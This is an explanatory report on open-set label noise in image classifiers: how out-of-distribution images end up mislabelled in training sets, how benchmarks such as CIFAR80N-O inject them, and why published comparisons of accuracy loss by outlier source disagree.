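# Open-set label noise: how out-of-distribution images in the training set affect image classifiers, and why their source matters

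## What is open-set label noise?

An image classifier is a program that sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes. It learns from a training set of images, each labeled with one class from the list, and in most large training sets some of the labels are wrong. Open-set label noise occurs when a labeled image shows something that is not on the list, such as a handbag labeled "bus" in a training set for telling buses from bicycles. *Iterative Learning with Open-set Noisy Labels* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2018) gave the problem its name and dropped the assumption, made in most earlier work on wrong labels, that the right label was always on the list.

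### Open-set and closed-set noise

Their example is a dataset with two classes, jasmine (the plant) and cat (the animal). If someone files a photograph of a cat under "jasmine", the label is wrong but the right one exists in the dataset. This is closed-set noise. If someone files a zoo map or a cartoon character under "jasmine", neither label fits, and this is open-set noise. The full set of cases looks like this:

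| What the image shows | Labelled "jasmine" | Labelled "cat" |
|---|---|---|
| Jasmine | correct | closed-set noise |
| Cat | closed-set noise | correct |
| Anything else | open-set noise | open-set noise |

The bottom row has no correct cell, and much of what is peculiar about the problem follows from that.

The classes on the list are the known classes, and a training image whose true class is not among them is an outlier. Many papers call outliers out-of-distribution (OOD) images, and call closed-set noise in-distribution noise. Whether an image is an outlier depends on the list as well as the image. *AEON* (Garg, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) shows several pictures labeled "airplane". A bird among them is closed-set noise because "bird" is also a class, while a helicopter is open-set noise because "helicopter" is not. If "helicopter" were added to the list, the helicopter picture would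 become closed-set noise, even with its label unchanged.

*Unveiling Open-set Noise* (Feng, Sebe and colleagues, 2025) defines this formally. It numbers the known classes 1 to A and the outlier classes A+1 to A+B. Every image has a true class, which can be any of the A+B classes, and a given label, which is always one of the known classes. If the two match, the image is clean. If they differ, the noise is closed-set when the true class is one of the known classes and open-set when it is an outlier class. A wrong label therefore cannot be both kinds, as *EvidentialMix* (2020) states explicitly.

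Real images don't always fit neatly into one class, so Feng and colleagues give each image a probability for every class and define its expected open-set share as the total probability on the outlier classes. With two known classes and one outlier class, an image with probabilities 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 has an open-set share of 0.7. Similar classes also make it harder to tell outliers from members of a known class. Zhao, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Open set label noise learning with robust sample selection and margin-guided module*, count a leopard or a Pallas's cat labelled "cat" as an outlier, though a zoologist might accept that label for the Pallas's cat. Wang and colleagues suspect that some of their outliers look so much like a known class that they act as closed-set noise "to some extent".

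### How outliers get into real datasets

Labelling images by hand is slow and expensive, so people often search the web for a class name and label the resulting images with it. But a word can have several meanings, and the search engine returns pictures for all of them. *Dynamically Visual Disambiguation of Keyword-based Image Search* (Yao, Sun and colleagues, 2019) points out that "coach" can bring up buses, handbags and sports instructors, and that "mouse" brings up the animal, the computer accessory and cartoons. Wang and colleagues found that a Google query for "jasmine" returned both the plant and a cartoon character. Photo-sharing sites add other errors, because users tag pictures for reasons that have little to do with their content. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Distillation* (2017) lists both such tagging and ambiguous words as sources of noise. Web collection produces both outliers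 and mislabelled images of known classes. Albert, Ortego and colleagues checked a web dataset by hand and found far more outliers than mislabelled images of known classes (*Addressing out-of-distribution label noise in webly-labelled data*, 2021).

### What a label does during training

The classifiers in this literature are neural networks that compute one score per known class. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each score and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials, so the results are positive and add up to one. The network predicts the class with the highest probability. Because the probabilities of the known classes must add up to one, the network cannot output "none of these". The closest possible output is an equal probability for every class.

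Training adjusts the network to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly the output fits the label. The usual choice is cross-entropy. For an image x with given label y it is

loss(x, y) = −log p(y | x),

where p(y | x) is the probability that the network assigns to the given label. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.9 costs about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 costs about 4.6. Differentiating the loss with respect to the score of class c gives p(c | x) − t(c), where t(c) is 1 for the given label and 0 for every other class. Each training step moves the scores against this gradient, so it pushes the score of the given label up and all the other scores down.

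If a ten-class network gives every class a probability of 0.1 for a picture of a house number labelled "airplane", the loss is about 2.3. The gradient is −0.9 for "airplane" and +0.1 for each of the other nine classes. A real airplane given the same probabilities would produce the same loss and gradient. The picture's content matters only through the features that the network learns to associate with "airplane". In this report, plain training means training with this loss on all the labels as given, with no defence against errors.

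Researchers then measure accuracy on a test set of correctly labelled images that the network did not train on. In the standard experiments, these images all belong to known classes, so outliers in the training set can lower the measured accuracy only by making the network worse at classifying images from those classes.

The noise rate is the share of the training set that is noisy. At a rate of 40%, a training set of 50,000 images contains 20,000 noisy ones. When both kinds of noise are present, Garg and colleagues use a separate rate for each. One of their settings has 40% closed-set and 40% open-set noise, which leaves 20% of the images correctly labelled.

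### Shared patterns first, odd examples later

Zhang and colleagues showed in 2017 that large, deep networks can fit purely random data perfectly, even though the labels have no relation to the images. Such a network has memorised its training set, meaning it has fitted the labels of individual images without learning any pattern that applies to new ones.

Memorisation takes time, however. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) studied what happens before networks memorise. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and on the handwritten digits of MNIST after corrupting 20% to 80% of the training data. When they gave the affected images random labels, accuracy on held-out images peaked before the network had fitted its training set, then fell as it fitted the wrong labels. In another experiment they trained a small network 100 times from different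 starting points, each time for a single pass through the data. Many real images were consistently classified correctly or consistently misclassified, whereas images in random data differed much less in difficulty. Arpit and colleagues conclude that networks first learn simple patterns that many images share, and only then memorise.

The gradients may explain why. According to *Memorization in deep learning* (2024), a survey, the gradients from correctly labelled images of one class point in a consistent direction early in training, whereas those from wrongly labelled images point in conflicting directions and largely cancel out. *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?* (2024) describes a consequence that Liu and colleagues found in 2020. Early in training, a network often predicts the true class of a mislabelled image, but it loses this ability later as it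 memorises the wrong labels. The network can never predict the true class of an outlier, because that class is not among its possible answers.

Arpit and colleagues also tried leaving the labels alone and replacing images with Gaussian noise, which is just random pixel values. These images are outliers as defined here, though the paper appeared before the term "open-set noisy label" did. Accuracy on held-out images again fell as the number of noise images increased. But they report the clear rise and fall for random labels on real images, so it is weaker evidence about outliers than later papers sometimes assume. With noise images in the training set, larger networks reached the best accuracy. They guessed that spare capacity lets a network store the noise without disturbing what it has learned from real data.

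Many defences against wrong labels rely on this order of learning. If a network learns the correctly labelled images first, then the images with low loss early in training are probably correctly labelled, and one can train on those alone, a method called small-loss selection. However, Sun, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Combating Noisy Labels through Fostering Self- and Neighbor-Consistency*, note that a high loss can come from an outlier, a mislabelled image of a known class, or a correctly labelled image that is hard. Small-loss selection can also keep mislabelled images. Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Sample Selection Against Label Noise by Cutting Mislabeled Easy Examples*, found that networks learn some mislabelled images early, and that these do more damage than other mislabelled images.

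### The datasets

Four collections of small colour images, all 32×32 pixels, appear again and again in the experiments.

- **CIFAR-10**, as Krizhevsky, one of its creators, describes it, has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images in ten equal classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck.
- **CIFAR-100** has the same number of images but 100 narrower classes, each with 500 training and 100 test images.
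- **ImageNet32** is the large photograph collection ImageNet, with its 1,000 classes and roughly 1.28 million training images, which Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *A Downsampled Variant of ImageNet as an Alternative to the CIFAR datasets*, shrank to CIFAR's size.
- **SVHN** (Street View House Numbers) holds more than 600,000 pictures of single digits, cropped from house numbers in Google Street View.

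The known classes usually come from CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. A researcher can replace a CIFAR image with one of the same format from another dataset and keep the original label.

### Two neighbouring problems

Open-set label noise is easy to confuse with open-set recognition, an older task in which unfamiliar classes appear at test time and the classifier has to notice and reject them. In *Partial-label Learning with Mixed Closed-set and Open-set Out-of-candidate Examples*, He, Feng and Yang (2023) distinguish the two by when the unfamiliar images appear, which in open-set label noise is during training. OOD detection, recognising that an image belongs to none of the known classes, is also a test-time task. A method that handles unfamiliar images well at one stage can handle them poorly at the other. Some researchers combine the two problems, as in *Learning with Open-world Noisy Data via Class-independent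 Margin in Dual Representation Space* (2025), where unknown classes occur in both training and testing.

Semi-supervised learning is the other related setting. Its training set has some labelled images and many unlabelled ones, which may well include outliers. An unlabelled outlier has no given label whose probability training could raise, so any harm it does comes through the label or target that the learning method assigns to it. In open-set label noise, the outlier already has a label, and plain training treats that label as correct.

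Garg and colleagues describe a family of methods, beginning with DivideMix, that remove the labels from suspicious images and treat those images as unlabelled. This turns a noisy-label problem into a semi-supervised one, but the out-of-distribution images are still in the training set, and Garg and colleagues argue that the methods' assumptions do not hold for these images.

### Why an outlier has no correct label to restore

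Suppose that CIFAR-10 contains a photograph of a cat labeled "dog". A method that spots the error can change the label to "cat", which gives the training set a good example. Now suppose that it contains an SVHN picture of the digit 7 labeled "airplane". No CIFAR-10 label is correct for this image, so relabeling it cannot fix the error. Wang and colleagues make this point about the same two datasets and add that the image continues to harm what the network learns, whichever CIFAR-10 label it is given.

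The same obstacle appears in methods that correct the loss rather than the labels. These rely on a transition matrix, a table of the probabilities that an image of each true class receives each label. Usually both the rows and the columns are the known classes. The row for "cat" gives the probability that a cat is labelled "cat" and the probability of each wrong label, but the digit 7 has no row. Feng and colleagues complete the table by adding rows for the outlier classes, but the labels still come only from the known classes, so all the probability in the new rows falls on wrong labels. *Instance Correction for Learning with Open-set Noisy Labels* (2021) makes a similar argument about label correction, that a classifier limited to the known classes will choose a replacement label from among them, which will also be wrong.

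More careful annotation would not solve this either. He and colleagues imagine an annotator who must label a picture of a tiger but may choose only among wolf, cat, retriever and husky. The annotator does not recognise the animal and settles on cat and retriever as the most likely labels. An expert on tigers would have no correct label to choose either. The remaining options are to remove the image, give it less weight, or train on a target other than a single class. Albert and colleagues use the last option, moving the target for a suspected outlier towards equal probability on every known class. For the digit 7 in CIFAR-10, equal probability would be 0.1 for each of the ten classes.

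## How are images from other datasets mixed into a training set?

Most experiments on open-set noise start from a clean dataset and swap some of its images for outside ones. Wang and colleagues did this to CIFAR-10, and Lee and Chung (2019), in *Robust Training with Ensemble Consensus*, did it to both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. For CIFAR-10 at a noise rate of 40%, the recipe goes like this:

1. Pick 20,000 of the 50,000 training images at random.
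2. Draw 20,000 images from another dataset, skipping any class that also appears in CIFAR-10.
3. Put each outside image in the place of one of the picked images and leave the label as it was.
4. Train on the result, then measure accuracy on CIFAR-10's own 10,000 test images, which stay untouched.

The labels stay the same when images are replaced, so every class keeps its 5,000 training images. The "airplane" class now has about 3,000 airplanes and 2,000 pictures of other things. Lee and Chung pick the images to replace from the whole training set rather than class by class, so the number of outliers varies slightly between classes, with a standard deviation of about 33.

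The label an outside image gets does not depend on what the image shows. *Robust Inference via Generative Classifiers for Handling Noisy Labels* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2019) used the same method at a rate of 60%, and its examples include a chair and a door, both labelled "bird". Feng and colleagues point out that earlier work often labelled outliers at random like this, and they call the result "easy" open-set noise.

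The random choice of images could favour one training method over another, so Lee and Chung built four noisy training sets for each setting and used the same four for every method. A validation set (extra images for tuning a method or deciding when to stop training) may contain noise, unlike the test set. Lee and colleagues tuned part of their method on 1,000 images with noisy labels, and Zhao and colleagues have label noise in both their training and validation images.

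### Replacing images or adding them

Replacement adds 20,000 outliers to the training set and removes 20,000 CIFAR-10 images. Losing those images would probably lower accuracy somewhat even if the outliers had no effect, so the accuracy gap between a network trained on the noisy set and one trained on clean CIFAR-10 reflects both changes. To isolate the effect of the outliers, one would also have to train a network on the remaining 30,000 CIFAR-10 images alone. Comparisons between outlier sources at the same noise rate don't have this problem, because each source replaces the same number of CIFAR-10 images.

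The alternative is to keep the whole training set and add outliers to it. Wei, Tao and colleagues (2021) did this in *Open-set Label Noise Can Improve Robustness Against Inherent Label Noise* to test whether added outliers could help a network whose original training set already has wrong labels. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, they took the outliers from 300K Random Images, a collection of natural images. These images had no CIFAR labels, so the researchers gave each one a random label from the known classes.

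When outliers are added to a dataset instead of replacing some of its images, the noise rate is their share of the enlarged set. Adding 20,000 outliers to an intact, correctly labelled CIFAR-10 gives a rate of 29%, and reaching 40% takes about 33,300. Adding all 300,000 random images would give 86%. In several of Wei and colleagues' experiments, however, half of the images in each training step are outliers regardless of the noise rate, because each step uses 128 images from the original set and 128 from the outlier set. With a larger outlier set, each outlier is used less often, so the network has less opportunity to memorise it.

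To compare added outliers with added closed-set noise, Wei and colleagues needed more images of the known classes than CIFAR-10 contains. They took them from CIFAR-5m, a set of 6 million synthetic images that look like CIFAR-10's. This makes the comparison slightly uneven, because the outliers are natural images and the added closed-set images are synthetic.

### Which CIFAR-100 images count as outliers?

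The phrase "outliers from CIFAR-100" can refer to different images in different papers. CIFAR-100 shares no class names with CIFAR-10, but it does include pickup trucks, buses, leopards and wolves. A network trained on CIFAR-10 could easily classify some of these as trucks, cats or dogs.

Wang and colleagues used only outside images whose labels are not among CIFAR-10's ten classes. If this filter works on class names, it removes nothing from CIFAR-100, and the wolves and pickup trucks remain in the training set. That would fit their suspicion that some of their outliers act partly as closed-set noise. ImageNet is harder to filter by class name because it divides dogs into more than a hundred breeds, so someone has to decide that a Siberian husky is a dog and leave it out.

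Lee and Chung sampled from only 75 of CIFAR-100's 100 classes and 748 of ImageNet's 1,000 to avoid images similar to CIFAR-10's. They credit these class selections to two earlier papers. SVHN needs no such filter because its house-number digits don't resemble anything in CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100.

Other researchers have also filtered out overlapping images. 300K Random Images leaves out pictures of CIFAR classes and the kinds of scenes found in the datasets Places and LSUN. Leaving out the scenes matters because Wei and colleagues use LSUN to test OOD detection. For Clothing1M, a set of about a million clothing pictures with many wrong labels, Wei and colleagues took their outliers from ImageNet and removed every class related to clothes. *OpenCIL* (2024), a benchmark for OOD detection in classifiers that learn new classes in stages, also filters its test sets. It drops 2,502 images from Tiny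 ImageNet, a smaller relative of ImageNet, because their content overlaps with CIFAR-100's classes, and keeps 7,498.

The strictest filter may not be the best one. Removing lookalikes gives a purer test of open-set noise, but it also removes realistic mistakes, such as the leopard that a web search for "cat" may well return. If two papers filter differently, both can report results for "CIFAR-10 with 40% CIFAR-100 noise" after training on noticeably different images.

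### How many images come from each outlier class?

Class filtering also determines how many classes the outliers come from. At a 40% noise rate, CIFAR-10 receives 20,000 outliers whatever their source. If a researcher samples evenly across classes, 75 CIFAR-100 classes supply about 267 images each, while 748 ImageNet classes supply about 27 each. The table below gives the same calculation for other noise rates and for SVHN, whose classes are the ten digits.

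| Outlier source | Outlier classes | Images per class at 20% | At 40% | At 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 10 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| CIFAR-100, filtered | 75 | 133 | 267 | 400 |
| ImageNet32, filtered | 748 | 13 | 27 | 40 |

These images are then spread over ten labels. Among the 2,000 outliers labelled "airplane" at the 40% rate, a given CIFAR-100 class appears about 27 times and a given ImageNet class fewer than three times. Outliers from CIFAR-100 therefore give the network far more similar pictures under the same wrong label. Lee and Chung suspect that this difference in class counts affects accuracy.

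The contrast is even greater when the known classes come from CIFAR-100, as in Lee and Chung's experiments with SVHN. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, so a 40% noise rate leaves about 300 images of each class. If the digits are equally common, the training set also contains about 2,000 images of each digit. Each digit therefore appears much more often than any known class, but its images are spread over 100 labels, with about 20 under each.

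Filtering also limits how high the noise rate can go. The 75 permitted CIFAR-100 classes have 37,500 training images in total. A 40% noise rate uses a little over half of them, but an 80% rate would need 40,000, which is more than are available. The 748 ImageNet classes have roughly 958,000 images, and a 40% rate uses about 2% of them.

### Damaged images as outliers

Wang and colleagues also made outliers without a second dataset, by damaging CIFAR-10 images so badly that they no longer count as examples of their class. They did this in three ways:

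- **Gaussian noise.** They damaged the image with random values of mean 0.2 and variance 1.0. Their networks receive pixel values scaled to between 0 and 1. On that scale the noise is strong enough to drown out most of the picture.
- **Corruption.** They turned 75% of the image black or white. A CIFAR image has 1,024 pixels, so 256 survive.
- **Resolution.** They shrank the image to 4×4 pixels and enlarged it back to 32×32. The result has only 16 pixels' worth of detail, one sixty-fourth of the original.

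Some of these images are arguably not outliers. A picture of a truck that has lost three quarters of its pixels may still look like a truck. If its label is "truck", it is a correctly labelled image of poor quality, and if its label is "airplane", it is closer to closed-set noise. Pictures of house numbers, however, are clearly outliers. Papers also use the word "Gaussian" differently. Wang and colleagues corrupted real pictures with noise, whereas Arpit and colleagues used images made entirely of noise.

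### Taking outliers from the same dataset

Borrowed images can differ from the originals in ways unrelated to their subject, such as the tight crops in SVHN or the blur in ImageNet32's shrunken photographs. Researchers call such a difference a domain gap. A network might use the cropping or blur to tell the outliers apart without learning what they show, which would make a method for finding outliers look better than it is. Feng and colleagues argue that such domain gaps can complicate the analysis.

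Feng and colleagues instead use some classes of a dataset as the known classes and take the outliers from other classes in the same dataset. They built CIFAR100-O from CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-O from ImageNet this way. The outliers then have the same format and source as the other images and differ only in what they show. They label the outliers either at random or with the most similar known class. On CIFAR100-O, they report results for noise rates from 10% to 40%.

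Wang and colleagues had already split ImageNet in 2018, to test their method at a larger scale rather than to avoid a domain gap. They chose 200 classes at random as the known classes and mixed in images from the other 800, which gave about 290,000 training images with 20% noise in each class. Roughly 58,000 of these are outliers, about 72 from each outlier class. Each known class has on average about 1,160 real images and 290 outliers. An intact ImageNet class averages about 1,280 images, so the outliers partly replace real images and partly add to them.

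Splitting one dataset leaves the classifier fewer classes to learn, so its accuracy isn't comparable with results on the full dataset. It also fixes the source of the outliers, so the benchmark can't be used to test whether CIFAR-100 images do more harm than images of house numbers.

### CIFAR80N-O and mixtures of both kinds of noise

*EvidentialMix* studies open-set and closed-set noise together because the two probably occur together in real datasets. The most direct way to combine them is to set a separate rate for each, as Garg and colleagues do.

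CIFAR80N-O, which *Jo-SRC* (2021) introduced along with a training method of the same name, combines them in a less flexible way. It treats the last 20 classes of CIFAR-100 as outliers and the first 80 as known classes. The 20 outlier classes have 10,000 training images, exactly 20% of the total. *Jo-SRC* then adds closed-set noise by corrupting a share n of the labels on the other 40,000 images. This corruption is either symmetric, with the new label drawn at random, or asymmetric, with the new label taken from a similar class. The overall noise rate is

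overall rate = 0.2 + 0.8n.

Papers usually name each setting after n alone, which understates how noisy the training set is:

| Setting | Outliers | Mislabelled images of known classes | Correctly labelled images | Overall noise rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric 20% | 10,000 | 8,000 | 32,000 | 36% |
| Symmetric 50% | 10,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 60% |
| Symmetric 80% | 10,000 | 32,000 | 8,000 | 84% |
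| Asymmetric 40% | 10,000 | 16,000 | 24,000 | 52% |

Every row has the same number of outliers, so if a method does worse at "symmetric 80%" than at "symmetric 20%", the cause is the additional closed-set noise. Outliers make up 56% of the noisy images in the first row but only 24% in the third, so open-set noise matters least in the settings that look hardest.

The choice of the last 20 classes also affects how similar the outliers are to the known classes. CIFAR-100 lists its classes alphabetically, so the outliers run from "squirrel" to "worm". They include tigers, wolves, willow trees and women, while the known classes include leopards, foxes, oak trees and girls. Many of the outliers are therefore closely related to a known class, which a filter like Lee and Chung's would try to prevent. Researchers still use CIFAR80N-O. Zhao and colleagues tested their method on it in 2025, and Sun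 and colleagues tested theirs in 2026.

### Another dataset called ImageNet-O

Feng and colleagues' ImageNet-O shares its name with an unrelated dataset of 2,000 images from categories outside ImageNet's usual 1,000 classes. Researchers use the unrelated dataset to test OOD detection. *OpenCIL* uses it only for this testing, so the images carry no false labels and don't affect what the classifier learns. Feng and colleagues report OOD detection scores as well as accuracy, so you can't tell from the type of score which ImageNet-O a paper used. The noise rate is a better clue, since only Feng and colleagues' version has one.

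## How much accuracy does ordinary training lose to each outlier source?

With CIFAR-10 as the known classes, ordinary training has lost 2 to 28 percentage points of accuracy, depending on the outliers, the noise rate and the network. Three papers from 2018 to 2020 compared several outlier sources, and they disagree about whether ImageNet or CIFAR-100 images do more harm. Their networks are small by current standards, so the results don't predict how much accuracy a modern classifier would lose.

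### Three early comparisons

Wang and colleagues used a seven-layer network with six convolutional layers, which detect small visual patterns anywhere in the image. They trained it for 100 epochs, or passes through the training set, without data augmentation (randomly shifting, cropping or mirroring the training images so that the network rarely trains on exactly the same one twice). The network reached 84.85% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10. They then replaced 40% of the training images, using three outside datasets and three kinds of damaged CIFAR-10 images.

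Lee and colleagues trained a much deeper network, a 100-layer DenseNet, and replaced 60% of the training images with images from CIFAR-100, ImageNet or a mixture of the two. The network reached 94.11% accuracy when trained on clean data. Lee and colleagues don't say whether they filtered the outlier classes or augmented the images.

Lee and Chung used nine convolutional layers and noise rates of 20% and 40%. They also used no augmentation, but they made memorisation harder by adding a little Gaussian noise to every input image and by using dropout, which switches off a random quarter of the network's internal signals at certain layers in each training step. Their clean score on CIFAR-10 was 90.59%. They tested SVHN outliers as well, but with CIFAR-100 as the known classes, where the clean score was 64.38%.

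The loss in the table is the clean accuracy minus the accuracy with outliers. Lee and Chung's scores are averages over four runs, taken at the end of training.

| Study | Known classes | Outlier source | Noise rate | Clean (%) | With outliers (%) | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 40% | 84.85 | 62.92 | 21.93 |
| Wang and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | Gaussian noise | 40% | 84.85 | 61.96 | 22.89 |
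| Wang and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet32 | 40% | 84.85 | 58.63 | 26.22 |
| Wang and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | Corruption | 40% | 84.85 | 57.40 | 27.45 |
| Wang and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | Low resolution | 40% | 84.85 | 56.93 | 27.92 |
| Wang and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 40% | 84.85 | 56.44 | 28.41 |
| Lee and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | 60% | 94.11 | 86.88 | 7.23 |
| Lee and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 and ImageNet | 60% | 94.11 | 81.58 | 12.53 |
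| Lee and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 60% | 94.11 | 79.01 | 15.10 |
| Lee and Chung | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet32 | 20% | 90.59 | 88.27 | 2.32 |
| Lee and Chung | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 20% | 90.59 | 86.74 | 3.85 |
| Lee and Chung | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet32 | 40% | 90.59 | 85.90 | 4.69 |
| Lee and Chung | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 40% | 90.59 | 82.64 | 7.95 |
| Lee and Chung | CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 20% | 64.38 | 59.08 | 5.30 |
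| Lee and Chung | CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 40% | 64.38 | 53.32 | 11.06 |

### The order reverses

Wang and colleagues found that ImageNet32 outliers lowered accuracy by 4.3 points more than CIFAR-100 outliers did. At the same noise rate, Lee and Chung found that ImageNet32 outliers lowered it by 3.3 points less. Lee and colleagues also found that ImageNet32 outliers did less harm, with a gap of 7.9 points. Accuracy with their mixed set fell between the results for the two pure sets, somewhat nearer to CIFAR-100.

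The 4.3-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance. A test set of 10,000 images gives a standard error of about 0.5 points at accuracies near 60%, and differences between training runs add to that. Wang and colleagues report one figure per source with no spread, but their paper gives two results for their robust method in the same setting, 79.28% and 79.77%. The gap is several times larger than either kind of variation, though repeated runs of plain training would be better evidence.

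Results from robust methods agree with the two later papers. *EvidentialMix* does not report scores for ordinary training, but it compares four robust methods on an 18-layer network at noise rates of 30% and 60%. When outliers were the only noise, accuracy was higher in 15 of 16 comparisons if the outliers came from ImageNet32 rather than CIFAR-100.

SVHN's rank is less certain. It reduced accuracy the most in Wang and colleagues' table, but neither of the other two papers tested it on CIFAR-10. Lee and Chung measured an 11.06-point loss from SVHN on CIFAR-100, which is not comparable with their CIFAR-10 losses because CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes and a tenth as many images in each.

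The network and training procedure affected accuracy more than the choice of outliers did. At 40% noise, CIFAR-100 outliers lowered accuracy by 21.9 points in Wang and colleagues' set-up and by 8.0 in Lee and Chung's. ImageNet32 outliers lowered it by 26.2 and 4.7 points, respectively. The most and least harmful of the six sources in Wang and colleagues' table are only 6.5 points apart. Even at 60% noise, the DenseNet lost less accuracy than the seven-layer network did at 40%.

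### What could have reversed it?

The three experiments differ in many ways at once:

| | Wang and colleagues | Lee and colleagues | Lee and Chung |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 7 layers | DenseNet, 100 layers | 9 convolutional layers |
| Optimiser | SGD | SGD | Adam |
| Starting learning rate | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Epochs | 100 | 120 | 200 |
| Dropout | not mentioned | none | 25% |
| Augmentation | none | not stated | none |
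| Class filter | excludes CIFAR-10's ten labels | not stated | keeps 75 CIFAR-100 and 748 ImageNet classes |
| More harmful source | ImageNet32 | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 |

(The optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into changes to the network, and the learning rate sets the size of those changes.)

Some of these differences can't fully explain the disagreement. Two experiments with 40% noise and no augmentation had opposite results, and Lee and Chung found the same order at 20%. Two experiments that used SGD also disagree, so CIFAR-100 can come out ahead without Adam. It can also do so without dropout, since the DenseNet had none.

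Lee and Chung's class filter removed about a quarter of the classes from each source, so if Wang and colleagues went by class names alone, roughly a quarter of their outliers were lookalikes. Many of the ImageNet lookalikes would be actual dogs, birds and trucks, which makes them closed-set noise, while those from CIFAR-100 would be relatives such as wolves.

But this alone can't explain the low ImageNet32 score. When Wang and colleagues mislabeled 40% of the CIFAR-10 images and used no outliers, the network reached 62.38% accuracy, higher than its 58.63% with ImageNet32. Turning a quarter of the outliers into closed-set noise should therefore not have lowered the score that far.

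The remaining possible explanations are network size, learning rate, image preprocessing and combinations of these. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) found that as they added randomly labelled CIFAR-10 images to the training set, a 101-layer network lost accuracy more slowly than networks of four and six layers. Network size may therefore help explain why the seven-layer network did so badly. But the added images came from CIFAR-10 itself, so this result doesn't explain why ImageNet32 reduced that network's accuracy more than CIFAR-100 did.

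When accuracy is measured may matter too, since it can fall late in training as a network memorises its outliers. Lee and Chung report both peak and final accuracy, and in their open-set experiments plain training ended within about 0.1 points of its peak. Wang and colleagues don't say which they used. The choice can change which outlier source gives the higher accuracy. In *EvidentialMix*, one robust method at 60% noise had a best score 0.4 points higher with CIFAR-100 outliers than with ImageNet32, but its final score was 3.8 points higher with ImageNet32.

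None of the three papers varied one of these factors while keeping both outlier sources. Lee and Chung repeated plain training on a different network, ResNet-20, but only with closed-set noise. A useful test would be to run the seven-layer network on Lee and Chung's filtered sets, then change the training procedure one step at a time.

### How much of the loss comes from the missing images?

Because replacement also removes clean images, the total loss at a 40% noise rate has two parts:

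total loss = (A₅₀ − A₃₀) + (A₃₀ − A_noisy)

Here A₅₀ is the accuracy after training on all 50,000 clean images, A₃₀ is the accuracy after training on only the 30,000 that remain, and A_noisy is the accuracy after training on those 30,000 plus the 20,000 outliers. The first bracket is the accuracy lost to the missing images, and the second is the accuracy lost to the outliers. None of the three papers reports A₃₀.

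The first bracket is the same for every source at a given noise rate, so it cannot explain the conflicting rankings of the sources. We can bound it roughly by assuming that outliers never raise accuracy above what training on the remaining clean images alone would give. The missing images then account for no more than the smallest total loss in the experiment, which is 4.69 points for Lee and Chung at 40% noise. At least 3.26 of the 7.95 points lost with CIFAR-100 outliers must therefore come from the outliers themselves. The same reasoning gives at least 7.87 of 15.10 points for Lee and colleagues' DenseNet.

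In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the bound is too loose to be useful, because even the mildest outlier source lowered accuracy by 21.93 points. Their robust method, which gives suspected outliers less weight, allows a better estimate. It reached 79.28% on the CIFAR-100 set with the same 30,000 clean images, so the missing images probably account for no more than about 5.6 of the 21.93 points. The true figure could be higher if the method's extra training objective, which pushes suspected outliers away from clean images, also made up for some of the missing data.

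Santana and Cordeiro (2026), in *Forget or Fine-tune?*, trained networks on the clean remainder directly. Their subject is machine unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of particular images from a network that has already trained on them. As a comparison, they deleted the noisy images and trained again from scratch. They used ResNet-18, an 18-layer network, with random cropping and mirroring, and averaged three runs:

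| Clean CIFAR-10 images | Accuracy (%) | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 95.11 | – |
| 35,000 | 93.77 | 1.34 |
| 20,000 | 90.98 | 4.13 |

If the same 4.13 points applied to Lee and colleagues' DenseNet, which also had 20,000 clean images left, the missing images would account for about a quarter of the loss with CIFAR-100 outliers and more than half of the loss with ImageNet outliers. This is only a rough estimate, because the networks differ. Augmentation also partly compensates for a small training set, so missing images probably reduce accuracy more in experiments without it.

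Santana and Cordeiro's open-set results have another problem. They report that plain training with CIFAR-100 outliers reached 95.11% at noise rates of both 30% and 60%, and they conclude that removing outliers and retraining makes a network worse. Both scores match the clean score to two decimal places, which would be very unlikely if outliers had replaced 15,000 images in one case and 30,000 in the other. They write in one passage that the outliers replaced CIFAR-10 images and in another that the outliers were inserted among them. If all the clean images stayed in the training set, they compared a network trained on 50,000 clean images with one trained on far fewer, which would probably do worse.

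Two other results give more reason to doubt the 95.11%, which is not good evidence that outliers are harmless. *EvidentialMix* tested robust methods on the same kind of noisy set, also with an 18-layer network, and the best one peaked at 92.9% with 30% noise and 90.6% with 60%. Plain training at 95.11% would have beaten every method there. Santana and Cordeiro also tested a set with 30% closed-set and 30% open-set noise. Deleting all the noisy images should again leave 20,000 clean ones, yet retraining reached only 75.64%, compared with 90.98% when all the deleted images were outliers. The retraining scores in the table fall plausibly as images are removed, but another group needs to confirm them.

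### Adding outliers without removing anything

Rolnick and colleagues avoided the missing-image problem by keeping all of CIFAR-10 and adding randomly labelled outliers to it. They trained a six-layer network on sets with different numbers of outliers. CIFAR-100 images lowered its accuracy about half as much as mislabelled CIFAR-10 images did. White noise, made of random pixels with the same mean and variance as CIFAR-10's, had no appreciable effect at any noise level they tried.

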